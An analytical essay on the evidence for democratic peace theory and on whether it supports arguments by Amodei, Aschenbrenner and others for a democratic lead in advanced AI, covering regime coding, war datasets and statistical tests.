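# Democratic Peace Theory as an Argument for a Democratic Lead in AI

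## What the democratic peace is and how it is measured

Democratic peace theory is a body of political science research based on the observation that democracies have rarely, if ever, fought wars against each other. Scholars have debated since the 1970s how solid this observation is and what explains it. Some people who want democracies to lead in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now argue, openly or by implication, that such a lead would make the world more peaceful. This argument depends on how democracies treat each other, so it matters what the theory claims and what its researchers count as a democracy and as a war. Advocates of a democratic lead often have other reasons that do not depend on the theory, such as resisting conquest by an autocracy.

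### From Kant to an "empirical law"

Discussions of the democratic peace usually start with Kant's 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, which argues that every state should have a republican constitution. A republic cannot go to war without the consent of its citizens, who would have to fight the war, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt afterwards. A ruler who owns the state can declare war without giving up his banquets or hunting, so he may do it for trivial reasons.

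Kant used "republic" to mean a representative government whose executive is separate from its legislature. He distinguished it from democracy, where everyone rules directly, which he thought was "necessarily a despotism". He did not expect republican constitutions alone to secure peace. He also called for a federation of free states, which might form around one powerful republic and grow as others joined, and he ruled out using force to change another state's constitution. His argument about consent gives a republic a reason to be cautious towards any enemy, including one that is not a republic.

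The statistical work began much later, with the American sociologist Dean Babst. He took an existing list of wars, applied a reasonably clear definition of elective government, and found no war between independent nations with such governments from 1789 to 1941. Babst published the argument in a regional sociology journal in 1964 and in a trade magazine, *Industrial Research*, in 1972. According to Ray's (1998) review of the field, *Does Democracy Cause Peace?*, almost no specialist in international politics noticed.

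Melvin Small and J. David Singer, who had founded the Correlates of War Project, which compiles the standard record of wars since 1816, set out in 1976 to discredit Babst's claim. They too found no wars between democracies apart from "marginal exceptions", but they attributed this to geography, since most wars break out between neighbours and democracies had seldom bordered one another. Later data on borders contradicted this explanation. As Ray points out, they also lacked information on the governments of states at peace, so they could not work out whether pairs of democracies fought less often than other pairs. Their paper still helped by separating the question of whether democracies fight less from whether they fight *each other* less. The political scientist Michael Doyle took up the narrower question in 1983, tied it to Kant, and concluded that "constitutionally secure liberal states"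 had yet to go to war with one another.

The best-known sentence in the literature followed in 1988, when Levy wrote in *Domestic Politics and War* that the absence of war between democracies comes as close as anything in the study of world politics to "an empirical law". People who quote the line tend to omit Levy's judgment just before it that the evidence conclusively showed democracies had taken part, proportionately, in as many wars as other states. Levy also thought that none of the proposed explanations for the peace between democracies had been rigorously tested.

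### Three versions of the claim

Levy's near-law is the *dyadic* democratic peace, the claim that two democracies (a pair, or "dyad") rarely or never fight each other. A single clear war between two established democracies, such as present-day France and Germany, would refute "never", but "rarely" would fail only if pairs of democracies turned out to fight about as often as other pairs of countries in similar circumstances.

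The *monadic* democratic peace is the stronger claim that democracies are more peaceful than other states towards all countries. Levy believed that democracies had gone to war as often as autocracies when all their opponents were included, which would make the claim false. Ten years later, Ray cited several newer studies that cast some doubt on that belief. The answer depends partly on whether "peaceful" means starting fewer wars or taking part in fewer, since a democracy invaded by an autocracy takes part in a war without starting it. The evidence Levy reviewed was less conclusive on who starts wars than on who takes part in them.

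The *systemic* democratic peace is the claim that the world as a whole becomes more peaceful as the share of countries that are democracies grows. There would be strong evidence against the claim if wars became more frequent over several decades while that share rose, and no other change explained the increase.

The dyadic claim does not imply the systemic one, because the spread of democracy can create more *mixed pairs*, meaning pairs of one democracy and one non-democracy. Ten states make 45 pairs. If one of the ten is a democracy, there are nine mixed pairs and no pairs of democracies. If five are democracies, there are 25 mixed pairs and only ten pairs of democracies. If mixed pairs fight more often than pairs of autocracies do, the spread of democracy from one state to five could bring more war, even if no two democracies ever fought. Mixed pairs would become rare only as the last few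 autocracies changed, falling to nine when nine states are democracies and to none when all ten are.

### Which states count as democracies

Every test of the theory needs a definition of democracy, and researchers have used very different ones. Small and Singer required regular elections open to opposition parties, a parliament at least equal to the executive, and voting rights for at least 10% of adults. Ray proposed that at least half of adults must have the right to vote and that power must have passed peacefully from one party to another through an election at least once. Ray's stricter rule excludes several apparent counterexamples from the nineteenth century, but it also classifies India as a non-democracy for roughly its first three decades of independence.

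Most of the statistical studies of the 1990s relied instead on Polity, a dataset started by the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr. For each year since 1800, Polity coders give each state one score for democratic features and another for autocratic ones. They look at how the executive comes to power, what limits other institutions place on it, and how open political competition is. Subtracting the autocracy score from the democracy score gives a number from −10 to +10. A typical cut-off for a democracy is +6, but Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg (2018), in *Regimes of the World (RoW)*, cite a count of at least 18 ways scholars have turned Polity scores into a list of democracies.

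The main alternative today is V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem asks experts on each country, typically five or more per question, to rate matters such as censorship and election violence, and combines their answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. Lührmann and colleagues count a state as a democracy if it scores above 0.5 on the Electoral Democracy Index and also passes separate tests for multiparty elections and for free and fair ones. A *liberal* democracy must also have effective checks on the executive, protection for individual liberties and the rule of law. Their classification differs from older ones on 7% to 12% of country-years (a country-year is one country in one year).

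The datasets currently disagree about the United States. V-Dem puts the country's electoral score for 2025 at 0.74, with an uncertainty range of 0.69 to 0.79, well above the cutoff for a democracy. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year, and *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) now classes it as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one. The Center for Systemic Peace, which runs Polity, scores the United States at 0 from 20 January 2025 in a notice on its website and states that the country is "no longer considered a democracy". That score deserves less weight than V-Dem's. The published Polity data stop in 2018, and the Pew Research Center leaves Polity out of its own charts because the project has lacked consistent funding and no longer updates its ratings every year. Still, anyone extending an old Polity-based study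 to the present would immediately have to decide how to classify the United States.

### Wars, disputes and dyad-years

There is more consensus on how to define war, and nearly everyone starts from the Correlates of War definition. Sarkees, in *The COW Typology of War*, gives this as sustained combat between organized armed forces that causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. The total combines deaths on all sides, including soldiers who die of wounds or disease in the war zone but excluding civilians. An *interstate* war must also have a recognized state on each side. This requirement excludes the American Civil War, since the project does not count the Confederacy as an independent state, and the wars of the United States against Native American nations. A coup that one democracy secretly sponsors in another also does not qualify unless armies end up fighting.

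The death counts are less precise than the 1,000-death threshold suggests. Governments hide or inflate their losses, and where historians report only "casualties", coders assume three wounded for every soldier killed. The documentation for *cow_war_inter*, a version of the war list for statistical software, warns of ten cases in which the recorded deaths total 1,000 or 1,001. Coders seem to have assigned the minimum to conflicts they had already decided to call wars.

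Wars are also rare, which makes them hard to study statistically, so researchers often turn to *militarized interstate disputes*. The project's records contain more than 2,400 of these between 1816 and 2014. A dispute is a chain of connected incidents, and *Rationale for the Militarized Interstate Event (MIE) Data* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) defines an incident as a threat, display or use of force by one state against another. Both a naval show of force that hurts nobody and the opening moves of a world war can qualify. Finding that democracies have few disputes with each other is therefore different from finding that they have few wars, and neither finding covers non-military pressure such as sanctions.

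Most studies then count *dyad-years*, each of which is one pair of states in one year. Britain and France in 1950 are one observation, and the same pair in 1951 is another. A study of 1946 to 1986 by Zeev Maoz and Bruce Russett, which Ray describes, began with 264,819 dyad-years, most of them pairs like Burma and Bolivia that had no realistic way of fighting. Keeping only pairs that shared a border or included a major power reduced the total to 29,081. Even then, two states that stay at peace add a new observation every year, although peace in one year is hardly independent of peace the year before.

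### Did Britain and Finland fight a war?

A case that critics have raised for decades shows how much these rules matter. Finland, a parliamentary democracy, fought the Soviet Union from 1941 to 1944 on the same side as Nazi Germany. Britain, a Soviet ally, declared war on Finland in December 1941 under Soviet pressure. Britain seized Finnish ships, imposed financial restrictions and sent bombers against mining operations under German control, but the British and Finnish armies fought no campaign against each other.

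Under the Correlates of War Project's older rule, a state takes part in an interstate war if it loses 100 soldiers or sends 1,000 into active combat, no matter which enemy they face. Finland met that test against the Soviets and Britain met it against the Germans, so a researcher who pairs every country on one side with every country on the other will record a war between two democracies. The project's page *COW War Data, 1816–2007* (2010) also distributes a newer dataset of warring pairs. Under its stricter rule, Britain and Finland were never at war, because each state must have lost at least 100 soldiers in battles with the other state or deployed at least 1,000 troops in such battles. The war begins with the first battle, whatever the governments declared.

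Defenders of "never" could also argue that Finland might not count as a democracy during the war under strict coding, because it imprisoned opposition leaders and left most decisions to a very small circle. This reply is weaker, because wartime Britain also postponed elections and detained people without trial, and a standard that excludes democracies once they behave like countries at war would make the theory true by definition. The battle rule is easier to defend because it was not written for Finland and it fits the theory's subject, which is whether democracies send their armies against each other. But the rule has to apply to all countries, so it also removes wars that existed only on paper from the conflicts between democracies and autocracies that researchers use for comparison.

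Levy put the number of wars between democracies over two centuries at zero to less than a handful, depending on the definition of democracy. It is therefore safer to say that democracies rarely fight each other than that they never do, because "rarely" holds under any of these definitions.

In either form, the finding is about pairs of democracies, which are a minority of all pairs of states. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, though borderline cases could put the number of democracies anywhere from 74 to 95. The counts of 87 and 92 give 15,931 pairs, of which 3,741 consist of two democracies and 8,004 are mixed. Nord and colleagues class China as a closed autocracy, a state without meaningful electoral competition for its top offices. The United States and China are a mixed pair in V-Dem's data, which are better maintained than Polity's. If Polity's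 notice about the United States were right, they would be a pair of non-democracies.

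## How the case for a democratic AI lead uses the theory

The most prominent advocates of a democratic lead in AI, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, want the United States and its democratic allies to develop very powerful AI well before China does. Neither cites democratic peace theory in making this case. Much of their concern is that an autocracy with the best AI could conquer other countries and suppress its own people permanently, which would be a reason to want democracies ahead even if the theory were false. But both also describe a more stable world after the democracies win, and to support that claim they need some reason to expect democracies with such an advantage to keep the peace.

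### Amodei's entente strategy

Amodei made his proposal in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the good AI could do. He predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, but he saw no strong reason to expect AI to make peace more likely by itself. He thought democracies would have to steer events towards peace, and suggested they do so through an "entente strategy".

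The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), quotes Amodei's central passage to attack it. Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. What he calls the carrot is an offer to share AI's benefits with more and more countries if they support the coalition's strategy for promoting democracy. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off if they gave up competing, took the benefits and avoided having to "fight a superior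 foe".

Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama had recently suggested that liberal democracy might be the final form of government. In Amodei's optimistic scenario, democracies would regain the advantage they had then and keep it.

If a coalition of democracies led in AI, adversaries might keep the peace because they would lose a war, and other countries might cooperate for the benefits. Both reasons would apply equally to a coalition of monarchies with the same technology. Democratic peace theory is relevant only if the coalition's members keep the peace because they are democracies, or if the strategy turns autocracies into democracies.

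### Arming democracies, within limits

*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's next major essay on the subject, from January 2026, is darker in tone. It asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", an AI system equivalent to perhaps 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Amodei finds it hard to see how other countries could defend themselves if one country's military controlled such a system and they had nothing similar. He doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably deter an attacker with this system, since powerful AI might find ways to locate submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. An autocracy could also use AI to watch and manipulate its own population, and would no longer depend on soldiers and police who might refuse orders. Together, these possibilities could produce a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship.

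Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, and second most about democracies with strong AI industries. Because AI tools need very few people to operate them, a democratic government might use them to get around the safeguards that stop its army and intelligence agencies from acting against its own citizens. Amodei adds that some of these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He would therefore arm democracies with AI "carefully and within limits", and says they should use it for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and asks for great caution with fully autonomous weapons, possibly with oversight from outside the executive.

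An essay in the magazine *Current Affairs* accuses Amodei of a "childlike, Manichean view of the world" in which democracies are locked in battle with autocracies. His ranking does not quite fit that description, because it also treats democratic governments as a danger, though mostly to their own citizens. For people in other countries, the main protection he offers is an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, including some offensive uses of autonomous weapons. Meanwhile, he wants democracies to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily, contain them, and use intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade" them from the inside.

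Amodei also considers a world in which several powers have comparable AI and none can overpower the others. This balance might prevent a war of conquest, but each government could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to resist with. He thinks it is important to prevent this repression even if the powers stay at peace and no country ever takes over the world.

Later in 2026, Amodei described the coalition in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other with AI, coordinate their safety rules, and promise not to use AI for repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies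 and then admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

Amodei's essay does not mention the democratic peace, and its conditions for membership do not include competitive elections. He wants the most powerful countries to be democracies, "or at least" wants strong protections against AI-driven repression. An autocracy might therefore be able to join by accepting those protections. It might well be peaceful, but the democratic peace finding would give no reason to expect that, because it covers only pairs of democracies.

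### Aschenbrenner's two-year lead

Aschenbrenner published his version in June 2024, a few months before Amodei's first essay. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than the best human scientists and engineers, to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and could even let its holder destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

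He worries about what a dictator would do with that power. Past dictatorships ended because rulers died, officers plotted or crowds rebelled, but a police force and army of obedient machines could remove most of these threats. He concedes that China's leaders might behave responsibly abroad even with superintelligence, but he thinks the record of similar regimes makes this too risky to rely on.

Aschenbrenner also thinks a long lead matters for safety. He argues that a two-year lead would let democracies pause for perhaps six months at a critical moment to make sure they could control their systems, whereas with a two-month lead they would keep going for fear of losing. He considers an early treaty between close rivals fanciful, because either side could gain an enormous advantage by secretly breaking it. He would seek a deal when the United States is clearly going to win. China would then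 agree to safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation system, in which countries received help with civilian nuclear technology and American power backed the rules.

Aschenbrenner's plan promises non-interference, so it would leave China's government in place rather than create a world of democracies. The United States and China would remain a mixed pair, and any peace between them could not be explained by the dyadic democratic peace, which applies only between democracies. Aschenbrenner attributes Americans' peace and freedom to their country's economic and military preeminence, an explanation based on power. He also expects the race itself to create "tremendous" incentives to strike first, at least initially.

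### An explicit appeal to the theory

A 2023 article in *AI and Ethics* refers to the democratic peace by name. It discusses how democracies could offset a military advantage that autocracies might gain from AI because they collect their citizens' data without restriction and may have fewer scruples about weapons. The article lists three historical links between democracy and security. Democracies keep the peace with each other because it is hard to persuade free citizens to fight other free citizens. They have been good at mobilizing whole populations for war. The democratic revolutions of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries benefited from cheap, accurate muskets, which broke feudal elites' monopoly on violence.

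Autonomous weapons threaten these links because machines need no motivation to fight and do not disobey when a war lacks legitimacy. The article proposes a "democratic offset", adapted from a Pentagon strategy of 2014 to 2018 that sought a technological advantage over China and Russia. Democracies would use open debate and citizen participation to dominate the AI battlefield. This would protect democratic values and give other countries a strong incentive to copy them.

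The theory is less important to the article's argument than its early appearance suggests. The article cites peace between democracies as one of the things that have made them successful, but does not argue that democratic dominance would bring peace. Its explanation for that peace covers only wars with free citizens on both sides, so it gives no reason to expect a democracy to be reluctant to attack an autocracy. The explanation also depends on citizens having to do the fighting, which autonomous weapons would change.

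### The argument for peace in steps

None of these writers sets out an argument from democratic leadership to peace in full. The reconstruction below supplies the premises that such an argument would need. Two of them are common to every version:

1. A state or coalition with a large lead in AI will be far stronger than everyone else.
2. A coalition of democracies can gain such a lead, and its members will remain democracies while they hold it.

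Two more premises lead to the conclusion that *the leading democracies will not fight each other*:

3. Democracies rarely or never fight each other.
4. Whatever keeps them at peace will still work when they have powerful AI, even if one of them has much more of it than the rest.

A different pair is necessary to conclude that *the leading democracies will use their advantage with restraint towards autocracies*:

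5. Democracies are less willing than other states to attack or coerce any country, whatever its form of government.
6. They will stay that way when they can win quickly and at little cost.

Finally, the conclusion that *autocracies will become democracies and so join the peace* needs three premises:

7. The coalition's offers, its military superiority and the spread of uncensored information will lead autocracies to become democracies.
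8. The new democracies will be stable enough to keep the peace as established ones do.
9. The wars that occur during the change will not outweigh the peace that follows it.

The research most directly supports the conclusion that the leading democracies will stay at peace with each other, since this requires only the dyadic version of the theory. Advocates need this conclusion least, because hardly anyone who wants a democratic lead is worried about a war between the United States and Britain. But it could still help hold the coalition together. Amodei wants its members to share chips and intelligence and to rely on each other for defence, and smaller members would find it easier to accept American superiority if they had no reason to fear an American attack. This assumes that the members remain democracies, and both Amodei's own warnings about powerful AI in democratic hands and V-Dem's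 recent downgrading of the United States are reasons to doubt that.

Expecting democracies to show restraint towards autocracies requires the monadic version of the theory, for which the evidence is much more disputed. Restraint also has to cover more than war, since a coalition could use threats, sabotage or economic exclusion without starting anything researchers would count as a war. Aschenbrenner thinks anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition and impose a plan on humanity, and he hopes the American constitutional tradition of letting different values flourish will prevent this. Like Kant, he puts his hope in institutions, but he offers no evidence that American institutions have protected foreigners as well as citizens.

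The entente strategy makes restraint harder to define. A coalition that threatened to fight only if attacked would deter aggression and could still be entirely peaceful. But the threat of force in Amodei's strategy is also meant to help persuade adversaries to stop competing with democracies. It can do that only if adversaries believe the coalition might use its superiority against a country that has not attacked it.

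The hope that autocracies will join the peace relies on two versions of the theory. If every country became a stable democracy, the dyadic version would apply to every pair of countries. The claim that the world would also grow more peaceful as more countries became democratic depends on the systemic version. Neither version explains how autocracies become democracies, so premise 7 needs separate evidence.

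In his 2024 essay, Amodei supported that premise partly by arguing that free information has a "good chance" of undermining authoritarian rule, as long as the rulers cannot censor it. The commentator Richard D. North (2025), who annotated extracts from the essay, replied that authoritarian governments seem quite good at controlling airwaves and handsets, and that he could see no obvious way for Western AI to get around them. North gives no evidence for this, but he is right that the argument depends mostly on Amodei's condition about censorship. Amodei's 2026 essay makes the premise look weaker still, because it describes AI surveillance and propaganda that could make an autocracy almost impossible to overthrow. The same essay mentions an "even stronger" position, that AI makes autocracy so dangerous that people can no longer accept it as a form of government. This would be a reason to want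 autocracies to change, but it does not show that they will.

Someone who rejected all three conclusions could still support a democratic lead. The argument from conquest and permanent tyranny requires only that an autocracy with a decisive advantage would be worse than a democracy with the same advantage, which could be true even if democracies attacked weaker countries fairly often. A voter might also prefer a democratic lead because democracies can remove bad leaders and correct their mistakes. The democratic peace adds to these arguments only when an advocate promises that the lead will make war less likely.

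### Tegmark's objection and the advocates' answer

Tegmark objects to an earlier stage of the strategy, the race to gain a lead. He thinks that if the West races towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans, China will almost certainly race too, and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race", which both sides would lose, because he expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. If he is right, it makes little difference whether a democracy builds AGI first, since neither voters nor a dictator would control it.

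Tegmark instead proposes developing "tool AI", controllable systems for specific purposes such as medicine or safer driving, and holding back AGI until its developers can give quantitative guarantees of safety. He compares this to the rules for nuclear reactors, whose builders must show that the risk of a meltdown is below a set level. The United States and China would each adopt such standards for their own protection, as they already do for drugs and aircraft. They would then have an incentive to harmonize their rules and press other countries to follow.

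Amodei's 2026 essay responds to this kind of proposal, though not to Tegmark specifically. He regards stopping or even substantially slowing AI as "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is too simple and the rewards are too large, and that if companies in democracies stopped, autocracies would continue because there is no way to enforce an agreement against them. Amodei would instead deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment, which might slow them down by a few years. Democracies could use this "buffer" to build AI more carefully and still finish first. Aschenbrenner's two-year lead serves the same purpose.

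Amodei concedes part of Tegmark's point when he agrees that taking time over safety is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of autocracies. His answer also depends on governments that may not cooperate. He complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even export controls and modest regulation. He also expects the buffer to last at most a few years, because China will eventually make its own chips. Tegmark's plan has a comparable weakness, because it works only if both governments believe that uncontrolled AGI would threaten their own rule. A government that expected to keep control of its AGI would have a strong reason to break the standards in secret, as Aschenbrenner warns.

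A reader who replied to Tegmark raised what may be the main disagreement, whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. The reader put Amodei's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 25%, and guessed that he would put the probability of permanent authoritarianism at 50% to 75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone who held both estimates could reasonably support the race that Tegmark opposes, and someone who reversed them could reasonably want to stop it, whatever they thought about the democratic peace.

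## The evidence that democracies rarely fight each other

Political scientists have studied the third premise, that democracies rarely or never fight each other, far more than the others. Most test it by checking whether pairs of democracies come into conflict less often than other pairs of countries. Critics generally accept that democracies have fought very few wars with each other, but argue that the number could be low by chance or because of something other than democracy.

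### How a dyad-year test works

A researcher starts with a table in which each row is a dyad-year, such as France and Germany in 1960. One column shows whether the pair had a war or a militarized dispute that year, as a 1 or a 0. Other columns show how democratic the two states were, whether they shared a border, whether they were allies and how evenly matched they were. The simplest test would compare how often a 1 appears for pairs of democracies and for all other pairs. But democracies might fight each other less because they are further apart or have the same allies, so most studies use logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each column while holding the others constant:

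log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × democracy + b₂ × shared border + b₃ × alliance + …

Here *p* is the probability of conflict in a dyad-year, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of conflict. If b₁ is negative, pairs that are more democratic have a lower risk of conflict than otherwise similar pairs. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the odds are multiplied when that coefficient's column rises by one.

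The method can only hold constant what someone has measured and put in the table. It also treats every 0 as the same. The political scientist Gary Goertz objects that a 0 can describe friends like the United States and Canada, rivals like India and Pakistan in a quiet year, or countries like Chile and Cameroon that have almost nothing to do with each other (quoted in Altman, Rojas-de-Galarreta and Urdinez, 2018, *An Interactive Model of the Democratic Peace*).

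### The main studies

In *Normative and Structural Causes of Democratic Peace, 1946-1986* (1993), Maoz and Russett excluded pairs of countries that had no realistic way of fighting. They found disputes in 714 of the remaining 36,162 dyad-years (Ray's figure for their work is lower). Pairs of democracies made up about 15% of the dyad-years in one of their samples, so if disputes had affected all pairs equally, about 105 of the 714 would have been between democracies. They found only 14 disputes between democracies, and no wars.

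They then controlled for wealth, economic growth, alliances, borders and the military balance. A shared border multiplied the odds of a dispute by about four, and an alliance cut them by about 40%. The effect of democracy is harder to read because of the way they combined the two states' scores. They gave each state a score from −100 to +100, based on Polity data, and calculated a joint score for the pair:

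joint score = (higher score + lower score) / (higher score − lower score + 1)

Two states that each score 80 get a joint score of 160, while states that score 90 and 70 get less than 8, although their average is the same. A state at 80 and a state at −80 get zero. Given the coefficient of −0.004, two states at 80 would have roughly half the odds of a dispute that a pair at 80 and −80 would have.

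The finding does not depend on this odd formula. The results were similar or stronger when Maoz and Russett simply divided pairs into democratic ones and all others, with 30 as the cut-off for a democracy. When they used a separate list of international crises, which includes only 27% of the dyad-years with disputes, the joint score no longer had a statistically significant effect, but the simple division did. Because one year's record is linked to the next, they also controlled for whether the pair had been in conflict the year before, and the other estimates hardly changed.

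Russett and John Oneal developed this approach in a series of studies, the first covering 1950 to 1985 and a later one 1885 to 1992. They used the score of the less democratic state in each pair because they expected the state with fewer restraints on its leaders to be more likely to cause conflict. This "weak link" measure avoids the sudden jumps in Maoz and Russett's joint score. Oneal and Russett also added trade and shared membership in international organizations. They found that democracy and trade were each associated with fewer disputes, even when they controlled for the other. Their results for international organizations were less consistent.

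Almost all of this work relied on Polity, so a flaw in Polity's scores could have produced the result. Altman and colleagues tested that possibility with V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index. They measured the average of each pair of countries' scores and the gap between them, rather than setting a cut-off for democracy. Their data covered 303,800 dyad-years from 1900 to 2000, and they counted only wars as conflict. Wars were less likely between pairs with a higher average (an odds ratio of 0.958, where a value below 1 means lower odds of war) and more likely between pairs with a wider gap (1.030). Both results were statistically significant after controls for distance, alliances, trade and military power.

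The two warring pairs with the highest averages were Poland and Lithuania in 1920 and Turkey and Cyprus in 1974. Altman and colleagues deny that these were wars between democracies in the full sense. In a classification based on V-Dem data, Poland was the only liberal democracy among the four countries. Their reading of the two cases is reasonable, but it brings back the kind of cut-off their method was meant to avoid.

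They separated the average from the gap to test a rival theory, that similar governments of any kind stay at peace with each other. Some earlier evidence supported that theory. In a 2006 study by D. Scott Bennett that they describe, compared with mixed pairs, pairs of autocracies were 35% less likely to come into conflict and pairs of democracies were 55% less likely. But when only wars were counted, pairs of democracies were 82% less likely to fight than pairs of autocracies.

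The published version of their work, *An interactive model of democratic peace* (2021), looks at disputes in which people died. It uses over 33,000 dyad-years of neighbouring states, according to the journalist Sam Ratner in *Checking In On Democratic Peace*. Fatal disputes again became less likely as a pair's average democracy score rose, and states with quite different scores could still be peaceful if their average was high. Ratner reports that clear autocracies also seldom fought each other, but that similarity did little to prevent conflict between governments that mixed democratic and autocratic features. Similarity alone therefore does not explain the peace between democracies, though democracy is not the only kind of government associated with peace.

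### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

A regression cannot adjust for a confounder that nobody has measured. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, therefore calculated how strong such a factor would have to be to explain the whole pattern. They used a method that the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues applied in 1959 to the suggestion that an inherited trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, so if smoking did not cause lung cancer, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

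This requirement is called the Cornfield condition. To apply it to war, suppose that democracy has no effect and that some hidden condition makes war more likely. A share *a* of ordinary pairs and a smaller share *b* of democratic pairs have this condition. Pairs that have it go to war at a high rate *h*, and all others at a low rate *l*. The war rate of ordinary pairs divided by that of democratic pairs is then:

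[a × h + (1 − a) × l] / [b × h + (1 − b) × l]

This ratio is largest when *l* is zero, meaning that every war comes from the hidden condition, and it then equals *a / b*. It also can't exceed *h / l*. If ordinary pairs go to war 47 times as often as democratic pairs, the condition must therefore be at least 47 times as common among ordinary pairs and must multiply the risk of war by at least 47.

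Imai and Lo write that to explain the peace between democracies, a confounder would have to be 47 times more prevalent in democratic pairs of countries than in others, and that the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer. Their wording is easy to misread because the 47-fold condition applies to factors that cause war. A factor that prevents war could meet this condition while being far less than 47 times as common among democratic pairs. Suppose that 99% of democratic pairs and 53% of other pairs had settled their borders, and that every war came from an unsettled border. Settled borders would be less than twice as common among democratic pairs, but unsettled borders would be 47 times as common among the other pairs (47% against 1%), which is enough to meet the condition.

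The figure also applies only to wars. For militarized disputes of all kinds, other pairs had 2.1 to 2.6 times the rate of democratic pairs, depending on the definition of democracy, so a much weaker confounder might explain the difference. For fatal disputes, the ratio was 2.7 to 7.4. For wars, the ratio was infinite under three of the four definitions, because the data included no wars between democracies. Under the fourth, it was about 47, and the only wars between democracies were in the 1970s. The figure therefore depends on how coders classified a few cases from that decade.

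The overall pattern also has regional exceptions. Pairs of democracies in Africa and the Middle East had disputes about twice as often as other pairs of countries there, under one of the two definitions with a regional breakdown.

Imai and Lo make it hard to believe that any one ordinary factor explains why democracies have so few wars with each other, but even a very large ratio would not show that democracy is the cause. Peace might make democracy more likely, which would produce the same correlation without any confounder. Several modest causes might also meet the condition together when none could alone. And the calculation takes the lists of wars and democracies as given, so it cannot correct coding mistakes.

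### Too few wars to tell

In 1994, the political scientist David Spiro argued that chance could explain the absence of wars between democracies. Wars are rare, and for most of the past two centuries democracies were rare too. Spiro examined the record year by year and found that in most years, an absence of wars between democracies would have been unsurprising even if democracy had no effect on war.

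The absence of wars between democracies is strong evidence only if we would otherwise expect several. Suppose that 100 wars began between pairs of states over some period, and that pairs of democracies accounted for 5% of all dyad-years (one pair of states in one year). If democracy had no effect, we would expect five wars between democracies. If wars are rare and independent, the probability of seeing none when *n* are expected is *e*⁻ⁿ. This is about 0.7% when *n* is five, so luck would be a poor explanation. But if most of the democratic pairs were too far apart to fight, as Costa Rica and New Zealand are, we might expect only one war. The probability of seeing none would then be 37%, and the absence of wars would be weak evidence that democracy prevents them.

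The calculation also assumes that each pair goes to war independently, but one large war can involve dozens of pairs. If the 100 warring pairs had fought in only 40 separate wars, and each war counted once, we would expect two wars between democracies by chance in the first version of the example. The probability of seeing none would rise from 0.7% to about 14%.

Russett replied that single years give samples so small that almost no pattern could pass the test. Combining the years gives the test a fair chance of detecting a difference. Maoz and Russett had also removed most of the distant pairs, and pairs of democracies still made up about 15% of the dyad-years in one of their samples. Those pairs had 14 disputes, compared with about 105 if they had fought as often as other pairs. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap in that period, even if disputes cluster among a few quarrelsome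 pairs. However, this evidence is about disputes, and Spiro's objection was mainly about wars. It also comes from after 1945, when there were about three times as many pairs of democracies as in the first half of the century.

Spiro also objected to how countries were classified. Altman and colleagues quote his example of Spain, which fought the United States in 1898. Doyle counted Spain as liberal only from 1978, while another scholar, using Polity data, counted it as a democracy in 1898. When the expected number of wars between democracies is only five or so, reclassifying a single country can change the result considerably. But reclassifying one or two wars would not erase a difference as large as the one in the dispute data.

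### An effect of the Cold War

In 1995, Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa divided the historical record into periods and found that pairs of democracies were significantly less likely than other pairs of states to have wars or serious disputes only after 1945, when most democracies were on the same side against the Soviet Union. They concluded that common interests had kept the democracies at peace, and that these interests might not last.

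Maoz and Russett had anticipated part of this objection. They controlled for alliances, counting two countries as indirectly allied if both had an alliance with the United States, and still found that democracy was associated with fewer disputes. They admitted that democracy might have had a stronger effect after 1945 than before, but had a different explanation. By then many countries had been democracies for a long time and had extended the vote to all adults, so other governments had more reason to trust them.

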